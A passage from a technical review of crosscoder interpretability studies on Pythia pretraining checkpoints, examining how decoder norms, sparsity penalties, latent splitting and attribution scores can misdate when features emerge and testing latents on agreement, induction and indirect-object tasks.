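Both sets of dates could be right, because the heads may copy text successfully from step 1,000 on while the middle layer only later develops separate directions for particular kinds of repetition. The dictionary could also add to the delay by splitting a concept over several latents that replace one another during training, which makes the later ones look newly formed. Dividing by the maximum norm also pushes the onset later for any latent whose norm grows slowly for a long time. In either case, steps 10,000 to 100,000 are not when Pythia learns to continue repeated text.

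Ge and colleagues tested more generally whether complex latents come later than simple ones. They took 100 random emergent latents from Pythia-160M and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of each from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), based on the ten passages that activated it most strongly. The correlation between a latent's rating and the time of its peak was 0.309 (p = 0.002).

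More complex latents therefore probably peak later, but the relationship is weak. It accounts for about 10% of the variation, and with 100 latents the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. The test also uses the time when latents peak rather than when they begin to form, so the same correlation could appear if complex latents began to form at the same time as simple ones but took longer to reach full strength.

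### From word statistics to features

The model's loss falls quickly in the first few hundred steps, although few new latents appear before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues propose that pretraining has two phases. In the "statistical learning phase", the model learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. In the "feature learning phase", it develops many sparse features, which lower the loss further.

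Their first piece of evidence concerns the model's predictions. Unigram statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, and bigram statistics are the frequencies of tokens given the previous token. Ge and colleagues estimated both from 10 million tokens of text and compared them with the model's average predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P is the model's distribution and Q the distribution in the text. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. In an invented language with two tokens that occur 90% and 10% of the time, an untrained model that gives each token 50% probability has a divergence of 0.51 nats. Once the model has learned the frequencies, the divergence falls to zero, even if the model cannot predict which token comes next in a particular sentence.

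In both Pythia models, the unigram and bigram divergences fell to low values early in training. At about the same time, the training loss approached the entropy of these distributions, which is the lowest loss a model can reach using only single-token or bigram frequencies. The loss adds information to the divergences because a fully trained model should also match the bigram frequencies on average, but its loss should be well below the bigram entropy because it uses more of the context. A model that matches the frequencies and has a loss close to their entropy gains little from tokens before the previous one.

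The second piece of evidence is a measure of how the latents share the available dimensions. For latent i at one checkpoint, Ge and colleagues calculate

dimensionality of i = ‖Dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (D̂ᵢ · Dⱼ)²

where D̂ᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all latents, including i itself. A latent whose direction is perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. Two latents of equal length that point in the same direction have one half each. For three latents of equal length at 120 degrees in a plane, each has two thirds, and the total is 2, the number of dimensions of the plane. The total is lower when latents crowd into some directions and leave others unused.

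The total fell and then rose around the turning point near step 1,000. In the 98,304-latent dictionary for Pythia-160M, it ended at about 70% of the number of activation dimensions. It was lower in Pythia-6.9B, which Ge and colleagues attribute to the smaller dictionary. They think the initialization latents are first spread out and then compressed to make room for emergent ones.

The 70% figure depends on the arbitrary scale of the latents. In the example with three latents in a plane, doubling one decoder vector and halving that latent's activations leaves every reconstruction unchanged but reduces the total dimensionality from 2 to 1.78. The measure comes from research on small artificial models in which the true features and their scale are known. But each crosscoder latent has the same scale at all checkpoints, so the fall and rise over training are more trustworthy than the final percentage.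 Rescaling each latent by its typical activation before the calculation would show whether the trend holds.

The phases may also not be cleanly separate. Sparse dictionaries are designed to find features that are active on few tokens, so the model could be learning other features before step 1,000 even if no new latents appear. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues found that singular and plural subjects are encoded by step 512, which suggests that some grammatical features form during the supposed statistical phase. Such features could exist for some time without lowering the loss much.

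Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions the representations effectively use in OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They found three phases rather than two. The changes reverse direction during training, which agrees with Ge and colleagues that the geometry of the representations does not change steadily. The number of phases seems to depend on what researchers measure, and the two-phase account is best read as describing the early part of the run, when the model moves from mostly using token frequencies to using more of the context.

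## How a decoder norm can give a false date

Decoder norms reflect something real in the model's activations, but the onset they give for a single latent can be wrong by thousands of steps. The sparsity penalty can suppress a weak feature, making it appear to start later than it did. The crosscoder can also represent one concept with different latents at different checkpoints, which creates onsets when no new concept has formed. And because the encoder takes input from every checkpoint, a latent can seem to exist before the model had the information that the latent represents.

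### When the penalty hides an early feature

In the earlier example with λ = 0.4, an L1 penalty shortened every decoder vector by 0.2 and removed the shortest ones. The table applies the same penalty to an invented feature that grows over training:

| Step | Best-fitting length | Length after the penalty | Rescaled length after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
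| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 21,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 143,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The feature passes the threshold of 0.3 at step 2,000, but the latent's onset is step 5,000. In the extreme case, the norm falls to zero although the feature is present. Minder, Dumas and colleagues call this "complete shrinkage" in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

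They also describe latent decoupling, in which two latents divide a concept that both sources share. Suppose a concept is present on 100 tokens at a late checkpoint and on 80 at an early one, with 70 tokens in common. The crosscoder could use three latents: one for the 70 common tokens, one for the 30 that are late only and one for the 10 that are early only. Or it could use two, a late latent active on 100 tokens and an early latent active on 80. If all nonzero activations and decoder norms are 1, both solutions have an L1 penalty of 180 and reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second uses one fewer latent. On a plot of decoder norms, the second solution looks as if one feature died and another was born, even though the model mostly kept the same concept.

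### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

Latent scaling tests whether a latent could help explain the activations at a checkpoint where its norm is close to zero. It takes the decoder vector D from the source where the latent is strong and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the vectors y at the other source:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β f(x)D − y(x)‖²

The sum runs over tokens x, and f(x) is the latent's activation. The same calculation at the strong source gives a second β. The ratio of the first β to the second is near 0 if the latent is really absent and near 1 if it is equally present in both sources. In the simplest case, where the latent is either on or off, β is the strength of the concept times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept occurs. If the strength is 1 on all of the active tokens at a late checkpoint, and 0.5 on 60% of them at an early one, the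 ratio is 0.3.

To find the cause of a high ratio, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on two parts of the activations, the reconstruction error and the reconstruction. If the concept appears in the error, the penalty has shrunk the latent. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already supply it, which suggests decoupling.

Their remedy is BatchTopK sparsity. For a batch of n tokens, it multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder norms and keeps only the nk largest products. This doesn't directly shorten the decoder vectors, so weak ones can survive. It also discourages duplicates, because every active latent takes one of the nk places. In the example above, the three-latent solution needs 110 places and the two-latent solution needs 180.

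The table compares the two methods on five pairs of models. A latent counts as specific to the fine-tuned model if its decoder norm in the original model is at most a fifth of its norm in the fine-tuned one, and as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | Specific under L1 | Of these, false | Specific under BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
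| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further training on reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK identifies more real differences than L1, so flagging very few latents doesn't fully explain its low error rate. Among the 3,176 latents with the most one-sided norms in each of the two Gemma crosscoders, 301 from BatchTopK had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 from L1.

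All five comparisons involve fine-tuning. There seems to be no published work that applies latent scaling to pretraining checkpoints or compares L1 with BatchTopK on them. The error rates probably don't carry over to pretraining. In the table, L1 does worst after fine-tuning on a narrow domain, perhaps because two nearly identical models have few real differences to find. Pythia changes far more between steps 2,000 and 143,000, so a larger share of the latents that look new should really be new. But a feature that grows over pretraining is weak at first, and shrinkage removes weak features.

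The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues use the L1 penalty and can have both problems. One of their latents, for compound nouns in scientific writing, affects the agreement task only at the second of three Pythia checkpoints. Latent scaling could show whether the other two checkpoints represent the same property through different latents. Shrinkage also matters for such causal tests, because removing a latent has no effect at a checkpoint where its decoder vector is zero.

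Ge and colleagues' design only partly protects against false dates. Their tanh penalty has little effect on strong contributions but shrinks weak ones almost as much as L1 does, so a weak contribution at an early checkpoint can still be lost. Their gate is also applied separately at each checkpoint, so a latent can be active at some checkpoints and inactive at others. Minder and colleagues tried a version of BatchTopK that likewise selected active latents separately for each model. More latents were labelled chat-only, but no more of them passed the scaling test, and decoupling increased. Ge and colleagues' gate may also encourage decoupling.

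### Remedies that protect the differences

BatchTopK can also cause the opposite error, missing a feature that existed only briefly, because it ranks latents by their total contribution over all sources. With 32 checkpoints, a latent that contributes 0.2 at each has a total of 6.4, so it outranks a latent that contributes 2 at only three checkpoints, for a total of 6.

*Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this bias for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and rare. It keeps BatchTopK but reserves 20% of the latents for what the two models share and gives them a larger budget of active places. An additional loss then requires the other 80% to predict the difference between the models' activations:

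‖(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)f′‖²

Here f′ is the code with the shared latents set to zero. The method found latents that changed the behaviour of ten fine-tuned models when researchers added or subtracted their decoder vectors. For pretraining, one could apply the same loss to each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, but this would mainly recover small changes that a joint crosscoder misses. It would not show that a latent flagged as new was absent before.

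Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues studied a related problem with L1 crosscoders in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Latents specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. In simulations, this happened when there were about as many latents as features, or fewer, but not when there were about nine times as many. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so a latent specific to one model has to explain more in that model to reduce the loss as much. As a remedy, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, with identical decoder vectors in both models and 10% to 20% of the usual penalty.

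A latent whose decoder vector is the same at every checkpoint fits pretraining badly, because it has no onset and cannot follow a feature that grows or changes direction. In one of the simulations, when both models had the same feature but rarely used it on the same inputs, the crosscoder represented it as two model-specific latents. This result is still directly relevant to dating, because a feature that comes to cover different tokens during training could split in the same way.

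### One concept in several successive latents

Ge and colleagues found splits of this kind in their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M. Latents 66688, 53542 and 42307 all respond to long passages with repeated text and contribute to induction. Each appears abruptly, lasts for one continuous period and disappears abruptly, and the three periods do not overlap. Someone who looked only at the last latent would conclude that the model learned to represent repetition late and suddenly, although the other two had responded to it earlier in training.

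To trace the concept, they searched every checkpoint, in dictionaries of several sizes from 6,144 to 98,304 latents, for decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to those of latent 53542. Decoder vectors for the same checkpoint can be compared across dictionaries because they lie in the same activation space, regardless of how the latents are numbered. A similarity of 0.7 is also unlikely to occur by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, although directions in real activations are less evenly spread.

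From step 2,000 on, almost every checkpoint had exactly one latent for repetition, whatever the dictionary size. But larger dictionaries used more latents for it over the run, each covering a different stretch of checkpoints, even though the model had represented repetition continuously.

Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages such splits because they waste space in the dictionary. This argument holds for exact duplicates but is weaker for latents that differ slightly. The three latents above are active on subtly different tokens, so a separate latent for each period fits the activations a little better. In a large dictionary, where space is less scarce, this small gain can be enough to keep the latents separate.

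The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent splitting over time either. It sums a term for each latent at each checkpoint, so two latents active one after the other incur the same total penalty as one active throughout. The version that He and colleagues use for the readout averages a latent's frequency over checkpoints, which makes the penalty even lower for the two latents than for the one. With their setting, the penalty for one latent that contributes strongly on 2% of inputs throughout the run is 50% higher than the total for two latents that each do so for half the run.

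Ge and colleagues describe temporal splitting as rare and found it mainly among latents that are active on many tokens. A better fit in each period probably helps most with these latents. The problem may therefore affect few latents overall but a larger share of the broad, context-dependent ones, which also have the latest dates.

Before interpreting a late, abrupt onset, a researcher should look for another latent that fades at the same time, points in a similar direction at neighbouring checkpoints and responds to similar passages. If there is one, the two latents should be tracked together as one history. Their norms can't be added, because each latent has its own arbitrary scale, but the average length of their combined contribution on a fixed set of tokens doesn't depend on those scales. Looking for the concept in a smaller dictionary also helps, because it should be split across fewer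 latents there, though a small dictionary is more likely to merge it with something else.

### The change of direction near step 1,000

The similarity test fails around step 1,000, because decoder vectors from before that step are nearly perpendicular to those from after it. If a concept passed from one latent to another at that step, the vectors on either side would have a similarity near zero, so the test would not detect the move. After step 1,000, directions turn slowly, and the final ones still resemble those from just after the change.

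If a latent's decoder direction changes completely between two checkpoints, the crosscoder treats it as one feature only because the same activation helps reconstruct both checkpoints' activations. On the tokens where the latent is active, both sets of activations contain a component that the decoder can predict, but that component may not mean the same thing at each checkpoint. Early in training, plural nouns might stand out because many of them end in the same few tokens, and later because the model has learned to represent their grammatical number. A single latent could cover both, with long decoder vectors throughout.

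It is also unclear whether the model carried a representation over or built a new one. A pure rotation of the whole activation space would turn all features together, preserving the lengths of their decoder vectors and the angles between them. Ge and colleagues' measure of total dimensionality depends only on these lengths and angles, but it fell and then rose around this time, which is evidence against a pure rotation.

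The evidence for a universal turn is weaker than it first appears, because Ge and colleagues averaged over emergent latents, which by definition have almost no norm before step 1,000. The direction of a very short vector means little, particularly if the gate was closed and training had stopped adjusting the vector. Latents with substantial norms both before and after step 1,000, such as many initialization latents, would give a better test. Plotting each latent's norm alongside its similarity to its final direction would show which ones really turned.

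The turn also limits latent scaling. If a feature pointed in another direction at step 512, no multiple of its final decoder vector would fit the activations there, and the test would wrongly confirm that it was absent. One way around this is to let the direction vary as well. The vector that best fits the latent's activations at an early checkpoint is

v = Σ f(x)y(x) / Σ f(x)²

where y is the part of the early activations that the other latents leave unexplained. A long v would mean that the early checkpoint contains something that goes with the latent. This version is more sensitive, but it also picks up anything correlated with the latent, so v should be measured on text that was not used to fit it.

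### Information from later checkpoints

The encoder adds up terms from all checkpoints, so a late checkpoint can determine when a latent is active at an early one. This can make a feature look older than it is.

Suppose a text mentions Darwin twice. At step 512, an invented model has the same activation vector d for both mentions. By step 143,000, it has learned to mark repetition, and the vectors differ:

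| | First "Darwin" | Second "Darwin" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector at step 512 | d | d |
| Activation vector at step 143,000 | p | q |
| Latent A | 1 | 0 |
| Latent B | 0 | 1 |

The encoder can use the late vectors to distinguish the mentions, so it activates latent A on the first and latent B on the second. If both latents have the decoder vector d at step 512, they reconstruct the early activations perfectly. Latent B, which marks repetition, then has a large norm at a checkpoint that cannot detect repetition. The training objective does not favor shortening B's decoder vector at that step, since only one of the two latents is active at a time and the penalty is the same as for a single "Darwin" latent.

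Ge and colleagues argue that training prevents unrelated features from sharing a latent, because whenever one of them occurred, the latent would also signal the other and add noise to the reconstruction. This argument holds for features that occur on different tokens, but not here, because the early feature (the word "Darwin") is present every time the late feature (a repeated "Darwin") is. Ge and colleagues also report that their latents have consistent interpretations, but these come from the passages that activate a latent most strongly, which are the same for every checkpoint.

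Their linear probes could miss the problem too. Suppose "Darwin" makes up 0.1% of tokens and half of the mentions are repeats. A probe that detects the word at step 512 and assigns even odds to a repeat has an average error of 0.0007 nats, while one that always predicts latent B's average activation rate has an error of 0.0043 nats. The first probe removes 84% of the error without any information about repetition. Testing the probe only on mentions of "Darwin" would be more revealing, because there it could do no better than chance.

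Some leakage probably occurs in practice. It would explain why Bayazit and colleagues reconstructed two earlier Pythia checkpoints slightly better when they added the final one, though that result does not show how many latents have false dates.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, faced the same difficulty in another setting. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token. They trained crosscoders on the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher. Since the joint code cannot show which model makes a latent active, they developed a "swap readout". It puts the activation h of one student checkpoint into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's input fixed. The pre-activations are then

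z = (E₁ + E₂)h + E₃h₃ + b

where E₁ and E₂ are the two student encoders, and E₃ and h₃ belong to the teacher. When one student checkpoint replaces another, the teacher's term stays the same, so any change in z comes from the student.

The two students' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, so training fixed the sum of E₁ and E₂ but left much of their difference at its random starting values. When one student input was filled and the other left empty, this random part was at least as large as the meaningful part, and the set of active latents overlapped with the swap readout's by only about a third.

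The swap readout therefore measures how the student's contribution changes, but it does not remove the leakage, because the teacher's term still helps decide whether a latent is active. In the Darwin example, holding the late checkpoint's input fixed would keep latent B active on the second mention, whatever the early checkpoint contained. The method also depends on the two swapped models being very similar, which may be true of neighbouring checkpoints late in pretraining but not of steps 512 and 143,000. Random differences between encoders should be less of a problem in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, where all encoders start from the same values.

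A more direct approach is to find the code without the encoder. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) do this for dictionaries of a single model, searching iteratively for the sparse code that best reconstructs each activation vector with the current decoder. With a trained joint crosscoder, one could run such a search using only the activations and decoder vectors of step 512. Latents A and B would then be interchangeable on "Darwin", showing that the early checkpoint does not distinguish them. Training another crosscoder without the later checkpoints would check this too, but more slowly.

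### Whether another seed gives the same dates

A date also needs to survive a change of random seed. Ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds share only some of their latents, as Paulo and Belrose found. A joint crosscoder might be more stable, because each latent has to fit many checkpoints, or less stable, because it can also divide concepts over time in different ways. The existing studies don't settle this:

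| Study | Seeds | What the comparison covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | No repeats reported | Nothing |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Three | Reconstruction, sparsity and dead latents |
| He and colleagues, on the readout | Several | Shares of latents by type of trajectory, and the median peak |
| Yu and colleagues, on distillation | One | Nothing |

None of these comparisons shows whether a particular latent reappears with the same onset. The comparison by He and colleagues comes closest, but two dictionaries can have the same median peak even if they contain different latents.

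One could answer this with measures from Choi and colleagues, who pair the latents of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm and then compare each pair's decoder vectors and activations. In simulations with known features, agreement across seeds correlated with closeness to the true features, at 0.90 for decoder vectors and 0.99 for activations. Agreement between seeds is therefore useful evidence that latents correspond to features, although a method could make the same mistake with every seed.

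The simulations, which used 768-dimensional vectors as in Pythia-160M, also give some reason for concern. With 3,072 equally common features, a top-k SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.18. Nobody knows how many features Pythia has or how closely its activations resemble this artificial data, but Ge and colleagues' largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the 12,288-feature test.

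Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for each code. On real vision and language models, this raised agreement between seeds by 17.6% for decoder vectors and 35.9% for activations, compared with the average of six kinds of SAE. They did not test crosscoders. A search that used all checkpoints at once might make joint dictionaries more reproducible, but it would still let information from later checkpoints affect the codes for earlier ones.

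The comparison would be fairly simple for a joint crosscoder because each dictionary has one activation per latent and token. Latents from two seeds can therefore be paired by their activations on the same text, and each pair gives two onsets. If the two onsets differed by no more than one checkpoint in most pairs, the onsets of the paired latents would be about as precise as the checkpoints allow. Claims about when single features appear should exclude latents without a partner.

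## Testing whether a latent affects the model's predictions

Researchers test whether a latent affects the model's predictions by estimating or measuring how the output changes when they remove it. A large decoder norm is not enough evidence, because later layers may make little use of what the latent adds to the activations.

Bayazit and colleagues compared latents' decoder norms with the effects of removing those latents in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. For each of four agreement tasks, they took the ten latents with the largest estimated effects, removed them one at a time at two checkpoints, and calculated the ratio of the two effects. The rank correlation between this ratio and the relative decoder norm averaged 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo, but was only 0.32 in one Pythia comparison. The relative norm therefore often indicates the checkpoint at which a latent matters more, but not reliably.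 Because the test covered only latents with large estimated effects, it does not measure how many latents with large decoder norms have no effect.

### The attribution score

The activation vector at checkpoint t is the sum of the latents' contributions, the decoder bias and a reconstruction error eₜ:

xₜ = Σᵢ fᵢDₜᵢ + cₜ + eₜ

This equation is exact, because eₜ contains whatever the crosscoder misses. Now let m be a number that depends on the model's output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". (A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities.) The gradient gₜ lists how fast m changes with each entry of xₜ. The attribution score of latent i is its activation times the rate at which m changes with that activation:

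Aₜᵢ = fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

Raising fᵢ by a small amount δ moves the activation vector by δDₜᵢ, so m changes by δ(gₜ · Dₜᵢ). The score is therefore

Aₜᵢ = fᵢ(gₜ · Dₜᵢ) = fᵢ × ‖Dₜᵢ‖ × (gₜ · D̂ₜᵢ)

where D̂ₜᵢ is the decoder vector scaled to length 1. If m responds roughly linearly, removing the latent lowers it by about Aₜᵢ.

Marks, Rager and colleagues developed this method for ordinary SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), and Ge and colleagues applied it to crosscoders. The decoder vectors in those SAEs all have length 1, so the norm drops out of the formula, but it remains in a crosscoder. The derivation holds the error eₜ fixed. If the software recalculated the error as xₜ − x̂ₜ whenever fᵢ changed, the error would cancel the change and every score would be zero.

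The attribution score includes the decoder norm as a factor, so the two are not independent evidence about when a feature appears. If a weak feature does not show up in one because of the sparsity penalty, it will not show up in the other either. The score's last factor adds new information because it measures how sensitive the output is to the decoder's direction. Attribution scores are also better than norms for comparing different latents because they do not depend on each latent's arbitrary scale.

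In an invented example with two activation dimensions, the first latent responds to plural nouns, and m is the logit difference between "are" and "is" after "The keys".

| | Plural latent, step 2,000 | Plural latent, step 143,000 | Another latent, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decoder vector | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 2) |
| Decoder norm | 0.6 | 1 | 2.06 |
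| Gradient of m | (0.5, −0.25) | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.5) |
| Gradient along the decoder's direction | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attribution score | 0.12 | 1.6 | 0 |

The plural latent's norm grows by two thirds between the checkpoints, but its score grows thirteenfold because the output has become more sensitive to its direction. The other latent has twice the norm but no effect on the choice of verb. He and colleagues found that hidden states can encode information that the model's readout does not yet express, so the information may be present at an early checkpoint even when the score is low.

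### Integrated gradients and the baseline

The attribution score uses the slope at the latent's current activation, so it can understate the latent's effect when that effect levels off. Suppose a latent at α times its normal activation raises the logit difference by 2α − α². At full activation (α = 1), the slope, 2 − 2α, is zero, so the score is zero even though removing the latent lowers the logit difference by 1.

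Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. Ge et al. and Bayazit et al. both use ten points, α = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9. In the example, the slopes at these points fall from 2 to 0.2 and average 1.1, close to the true effect of 1. The estimate is slightly high because the points include the start of the path but not the end.

Marks and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with exact effects on 30 inputs in Pythia-70M. The single-slope estimate was usually accurate, but it underestimated effects in the residual stream of the early layers and in the first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Integrated gradients was considerably more accurate there. They tested only the fully trained model, so their result may not hold for early checkpoints.

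Even a good average slope can differ from the effect of removing one latent. Integrated gradients scales all the latents in a layer together so that the same ten gradient calculations can score every one of them. Suppose two latents carry the same information and either one is enough to raise the logit difference by 1. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the difference by 1. Integrated gradients gives each a score of about 0.5, which is a reasonable way to share the credit but a poor prediction of the effect of removing only one.

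The baseline can be zero, as in these examples, or it can come from a second input. For agreement, the clean input x might be "The teachers near the desk" and the corrupted input x̃ "The teacher near the desk". The score then uses the difference between the latent's activations on the two inputs:

Aₜᵢ = [fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] × (gₜ · Dₜᵢ)

A latent for furniture that is equally active on "desk" in both sentences gets a score of zero. With a zero baseline, it could score highly if the later layers depend on it to process the sentence. The paired version therefore isolates what makes the model predict one verb form over the other. Ge and colleagues add that pairing makes the linear estimate more accurate, because most latents change little between the two inputs.

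### Choosing the output measure

Ge and colleagues used three kinds of task:

| Task | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | "The teachers near the desk", followed by "are" | Logit of the correct verb form minus logit of the wrong one |
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", followed by "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
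| Induction | Random tokens with a pattern that occurs twice, followed by a capital letter | Log-probability of the correct letter |

They used corrupted inputs for the first two tasks and a zero baseline for induction, which has no natural corrupted version. Bayazit and colleagues used a zero baseline for agreement and measured the difference between log-probabilities, which equals the logit difference because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from both.

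A logit difference depends only on the two tokens it compares. It is 0.69 if the model gives "are" a probability of 2% and "is" 1%, and also if the probabilities are 40% and 20%. This makes it suitable for studying agreement, since it doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to verbs overall. The log-probability of the correct token is affected by that too. It is −3.9 in the first case and −0.9 in the second, and it equals the negative of the model's cross-entropy loss at that position.

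Pretraining reduces the average of this loss over ordinary text, so that average is a natural measure of what a latent contributes overall. To use it, one would run a sample of N tokens through checkpoint t, add up the losses to get a total L, and calculate

Aₜᵢ = −(1/N) Σⱼ fᵢ(j) × (∂L/∂xₜ(j) · Dₜᵢ)

where j runs over the token positions. The gradient has to come from the total loss because an activation at one position also affects predictions at later positions. The minus sign makes the score positive for latents that lower the loss. Its unit is nats per token, the same as for added loss.

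A latent that lowers the loss by 0.3 nats on one token and raises it by 0.3 nats on another has an average score of zero, even though it affects both predictions. Reporting the mean squared score as well would reveal these effects.

The single slope is also likely to fail for well-trained models. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, so making a useful latent slightly stronger or weaker everywhere may hardly change that loss, even if removing the latent would do a lot of damage. This is less true of early checkpoints, so a latent's score could fall during training without the latent becoming less important. Using integrated gradients or actually removing the latent would avoid much of this problem.

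No published study seems to have scored the latents of a joint crosscoder by average next-token loss across checkpoints. Ge and colleagues' induction test is similar, but it uses artificial sequences and one prediction per sequence. Marks and colleagues used the loss on groups of real passages, with a zero baseline, but only for the final Pythia-70M checkpoint and with ordinary SAEs.

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) calculated scores of this kind at eight checkpoints of seven models. They multiplied each component's contribution by the gradient of the loss, and recorded both the mean squared score and the square of the mean score. But they fitted a new set of components at every checkpoint, so their scores cannot show how any one component's effect changes during training.

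### Agreement, induction and indirect objects in Pythia-160M

Ge and colleagues applied integrated gradients to their crosscoder with 98,304 latents for layer 6 of Pythia-160M. They used 1,000 samples per task, including four variants of agreement, and ranked latents by their average score over all 32 checkpoints. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", they describe five important latents, listed here roughly in order of appearance:

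| Latent | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| 18341 | Plural nouns |
| 47045 | Plural nouns, especially subjects |
| 68813 | Compound subjects, and phrases after a noun, such as "near the desk" |
| 50159 | The ends of such phrases |
| 69636 | The ends of such phrases, more accurately than 50159 |

The latents for plural nouns affect the model's predictions earlier in training than those for the phrase after the noun. This order is plausible, because the model has to represent that "teachers" is plural before it can carry that information past "desk". Marks and colleagues found that in the fully trained Pythia-70M, some latents detect the subject's number, others detect the phrase that follows, and attention moves the number information to the end of that phrase.

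The descriptions of latents 50159 and 69636 are probably incomplete. The phrase "near the desk" ends at the same place whether the subject is "teacher" or "teachers", so a latent that only marked the end of the phrase would be equally active in both sentences, and the paired formula would give it a score of zero. The high scores suggest that these latents also depend on whether the subject is plural. Comparing their activations on the two versions of each sentence would show whether they do.

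Latents 68813, 50159 and 69636 each have the largest effect at different points in training. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing one component with another. Temporal splitting is another possible explanation for 50159 and 69636, which have nearly the same description. The attribution scores depend on the same decoder vectors, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

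Ge and colleagues then tested the rankings by changing the activations directly. Removing a few tens of the highest-ranked latents broke performance on every task, across checkpoints. Keeping only a few tens of them and removing all other latents restored performance on agreement and induction. These results are much stronger evidence than the scores alone, because they do not rely on a linear estimate.

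Indirect object identification is the exception, because removing the top latents greatly reduces performance but keeping only those latents does not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task needs many interacting features, and that the ones that distinguish the two names are only part of the computation. The paired score makes this outcome more likely because it assigns zero to a latent that is equally active in both versions of a sentence, even if the model needs that latent to predict a name. Ge and colleagues' general conclusion that the top latents are both necessary and sufficient therefore holds for agreement and induction, but for indirect object identification the top latents are necessary and not sufficient.

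The ranking also favours latents that matter early, because most of the checkpoints are early. A latent that matters only from step 47,000 onwards matters for two thirds of the run, but its average score is a quarter of what it would be if it mattered equally at every checkpoint. Ranking latents separately at each checkpoint would avoid this.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen latents would also give a useful comparison. In their study of the readout, He and colleagues match the random latents to the important ones by norm, frequency and the sign of their effect. They also select the important latents on one half of the examples and test them on the other. Ge and colleagues do not describe either control. Removing a few tens of random latents out of 98,304 would probably not have the same effect, but removing other latents with similarly large contributions might do considerable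 damage.

### How the reconstruction error limits these tests

The reconstruction error can contain information that matters for the task. Suppose the error in the two-dimensional example at step 143,000 is (0.3, −0.4). Its length is 0.5, a quarter that of the plural latent's contribution, but its effect on the logit difference, gₜ · eₜ, is 0.8, half as large as the latent's.

If researchers keep the reconstruction error when they remove all but the top latents, the error may help restore performance, so the latents alone may not be sufficient. If they remove the error too, they are testing a model that the reconstruction has already damaged, and for joint crosscoders this damage can exceed half a nat of loss. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M and limited how much performance the latents could recover. Removing the errors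 in attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

Ge and colleagues train their crosscoder to reconstruct the residual stream, where reconstruction error matters most. They include this error when they calculate attribution scores but do not state whether they leave it in when they keep only the top latents.

The size of the error can also change between checkpoints. If the crosscoder reconstructs one checkpoint better than another, part of an effect may move from the error to the latents without any change in the model. To check for this, one can calculate gₜ · eₜ at each checkpoint and report it next to the latents' scores. Marks and colleagues treat errors as separate components, and they noticed that better SAEs left a smaller share of the total effect to the errors.

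When a test keeps only the top latents, information from later checkpoints can leak into an early checkpoint's results through the shared code. Good performance therefore does not show that the early model could have achieved it with those features.

### Searching for a sufficient set of components

Bernas and colleagues approach the question from the other direction. Instead of scoring components and then testing the best ones, they search directly for a small set that preserves the model's predictions. At each checkpoint, they decompose the activations of one layer into components with directions vᵢ and activations uᵢ, using four standard methods of matrix factorization. They then give each component a weight zᵢ between 0 and 1, which together form a mask, and replace the original activation with

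x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢuᵢvᵢ

where b is a constant vector. The rest of the model runs on this reconstruction. An optimizer adjusts the weights to minimise

D(p‖p̂) + 0.001 Σᵢ zᵢ

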